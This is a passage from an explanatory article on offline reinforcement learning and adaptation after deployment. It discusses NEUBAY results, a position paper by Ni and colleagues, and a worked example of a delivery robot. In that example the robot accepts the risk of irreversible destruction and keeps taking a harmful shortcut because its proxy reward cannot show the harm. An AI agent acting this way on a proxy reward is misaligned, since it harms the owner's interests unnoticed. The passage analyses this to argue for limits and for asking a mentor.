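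A large penalty reduced every average score, but it didn't reduce the score on every dataset. On data from a partly trained hopper, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Memory was essential in the ant mazes but made little difference in locomotion, where removing it helped slightly on NeoRL. Much of NEUBAY's success in locomotion therefore seems to come from training on long imagined trajectories rather than from learning during the test.

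Several of the same researchers make a broader argument in a position paper, *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, September 2026). They argue that offline training should prepare an agent to keep learning if it will do so after deployment. The agent should remember what has happened, keep some probability of trying uncertain actions, and change its behavior when they fail. If training pushes an action's probability close to zero, the agent may never take it often enough to discover that it is good.

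The paper reports no new experiments, and it accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary. It notes that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves with experience, and proposes scoring agents over several episodes, both in environments that match the data and in ones that have changed. Researchers don't yet have a theory of which datasets favour adaptive policies over fixed ones.

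### When the first try teaches nothing

Trying the shortcut once works well in the opening table because the robot survives a bad trip and can tell that it was bad. If a harmful shortcut instead destroyed the robot on its first trip, the return in that case would fall from 574 to −20, but the average would still be 898. A robot that maximises expected return would therefore accept a one-in-ten chance of destruction. It would refuse if a bad crossing meant a loss of 20,000 and its hypotheses included that loss. Averaging over hypotheses doesn't by itself rule out irreversible experiments, so somebody has to limit what the agent may try or give it a mentor to ask first.

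The robot also has to observe the harm. Suppose its reward signal is a proxy that gives 10 for the shortcut whether or not the owner minds. If the robot mistakes the proxy for the true reward, it concludes after one crossing that the shortcut is harmless. If it knows the signal is a proxy, it expects 10 under both hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, a robot that maximises expected return keeps taking the shortcut, and its average true return falls from 957.4 to 700.

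The experiments with APE-V and NEUBAY don't cover this case, because the agents observed the same kind of reward that the researchers used to score them. The experiments are evidence that adaptation can help with unknown movements, and with unknown rewards that the agent can observe. Ni and colleagues allow for deployments in which the agent sees no rewards and its memory contains only states and actions. An agent can't learn what its owner wants from such a memory, just as the delivery robot can't from its logs of gravel crossings.

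Asking therefore helps most when the robot can't detect the harm from its reward signal. In that case, a correct answer before the first trip raises its average from 700 to 960, compared with an increase from 957.4 to 960 when it can see the harm for itself. But the person answering has to know about the harm, unlike the raters who missed the damage to the tree's roots.
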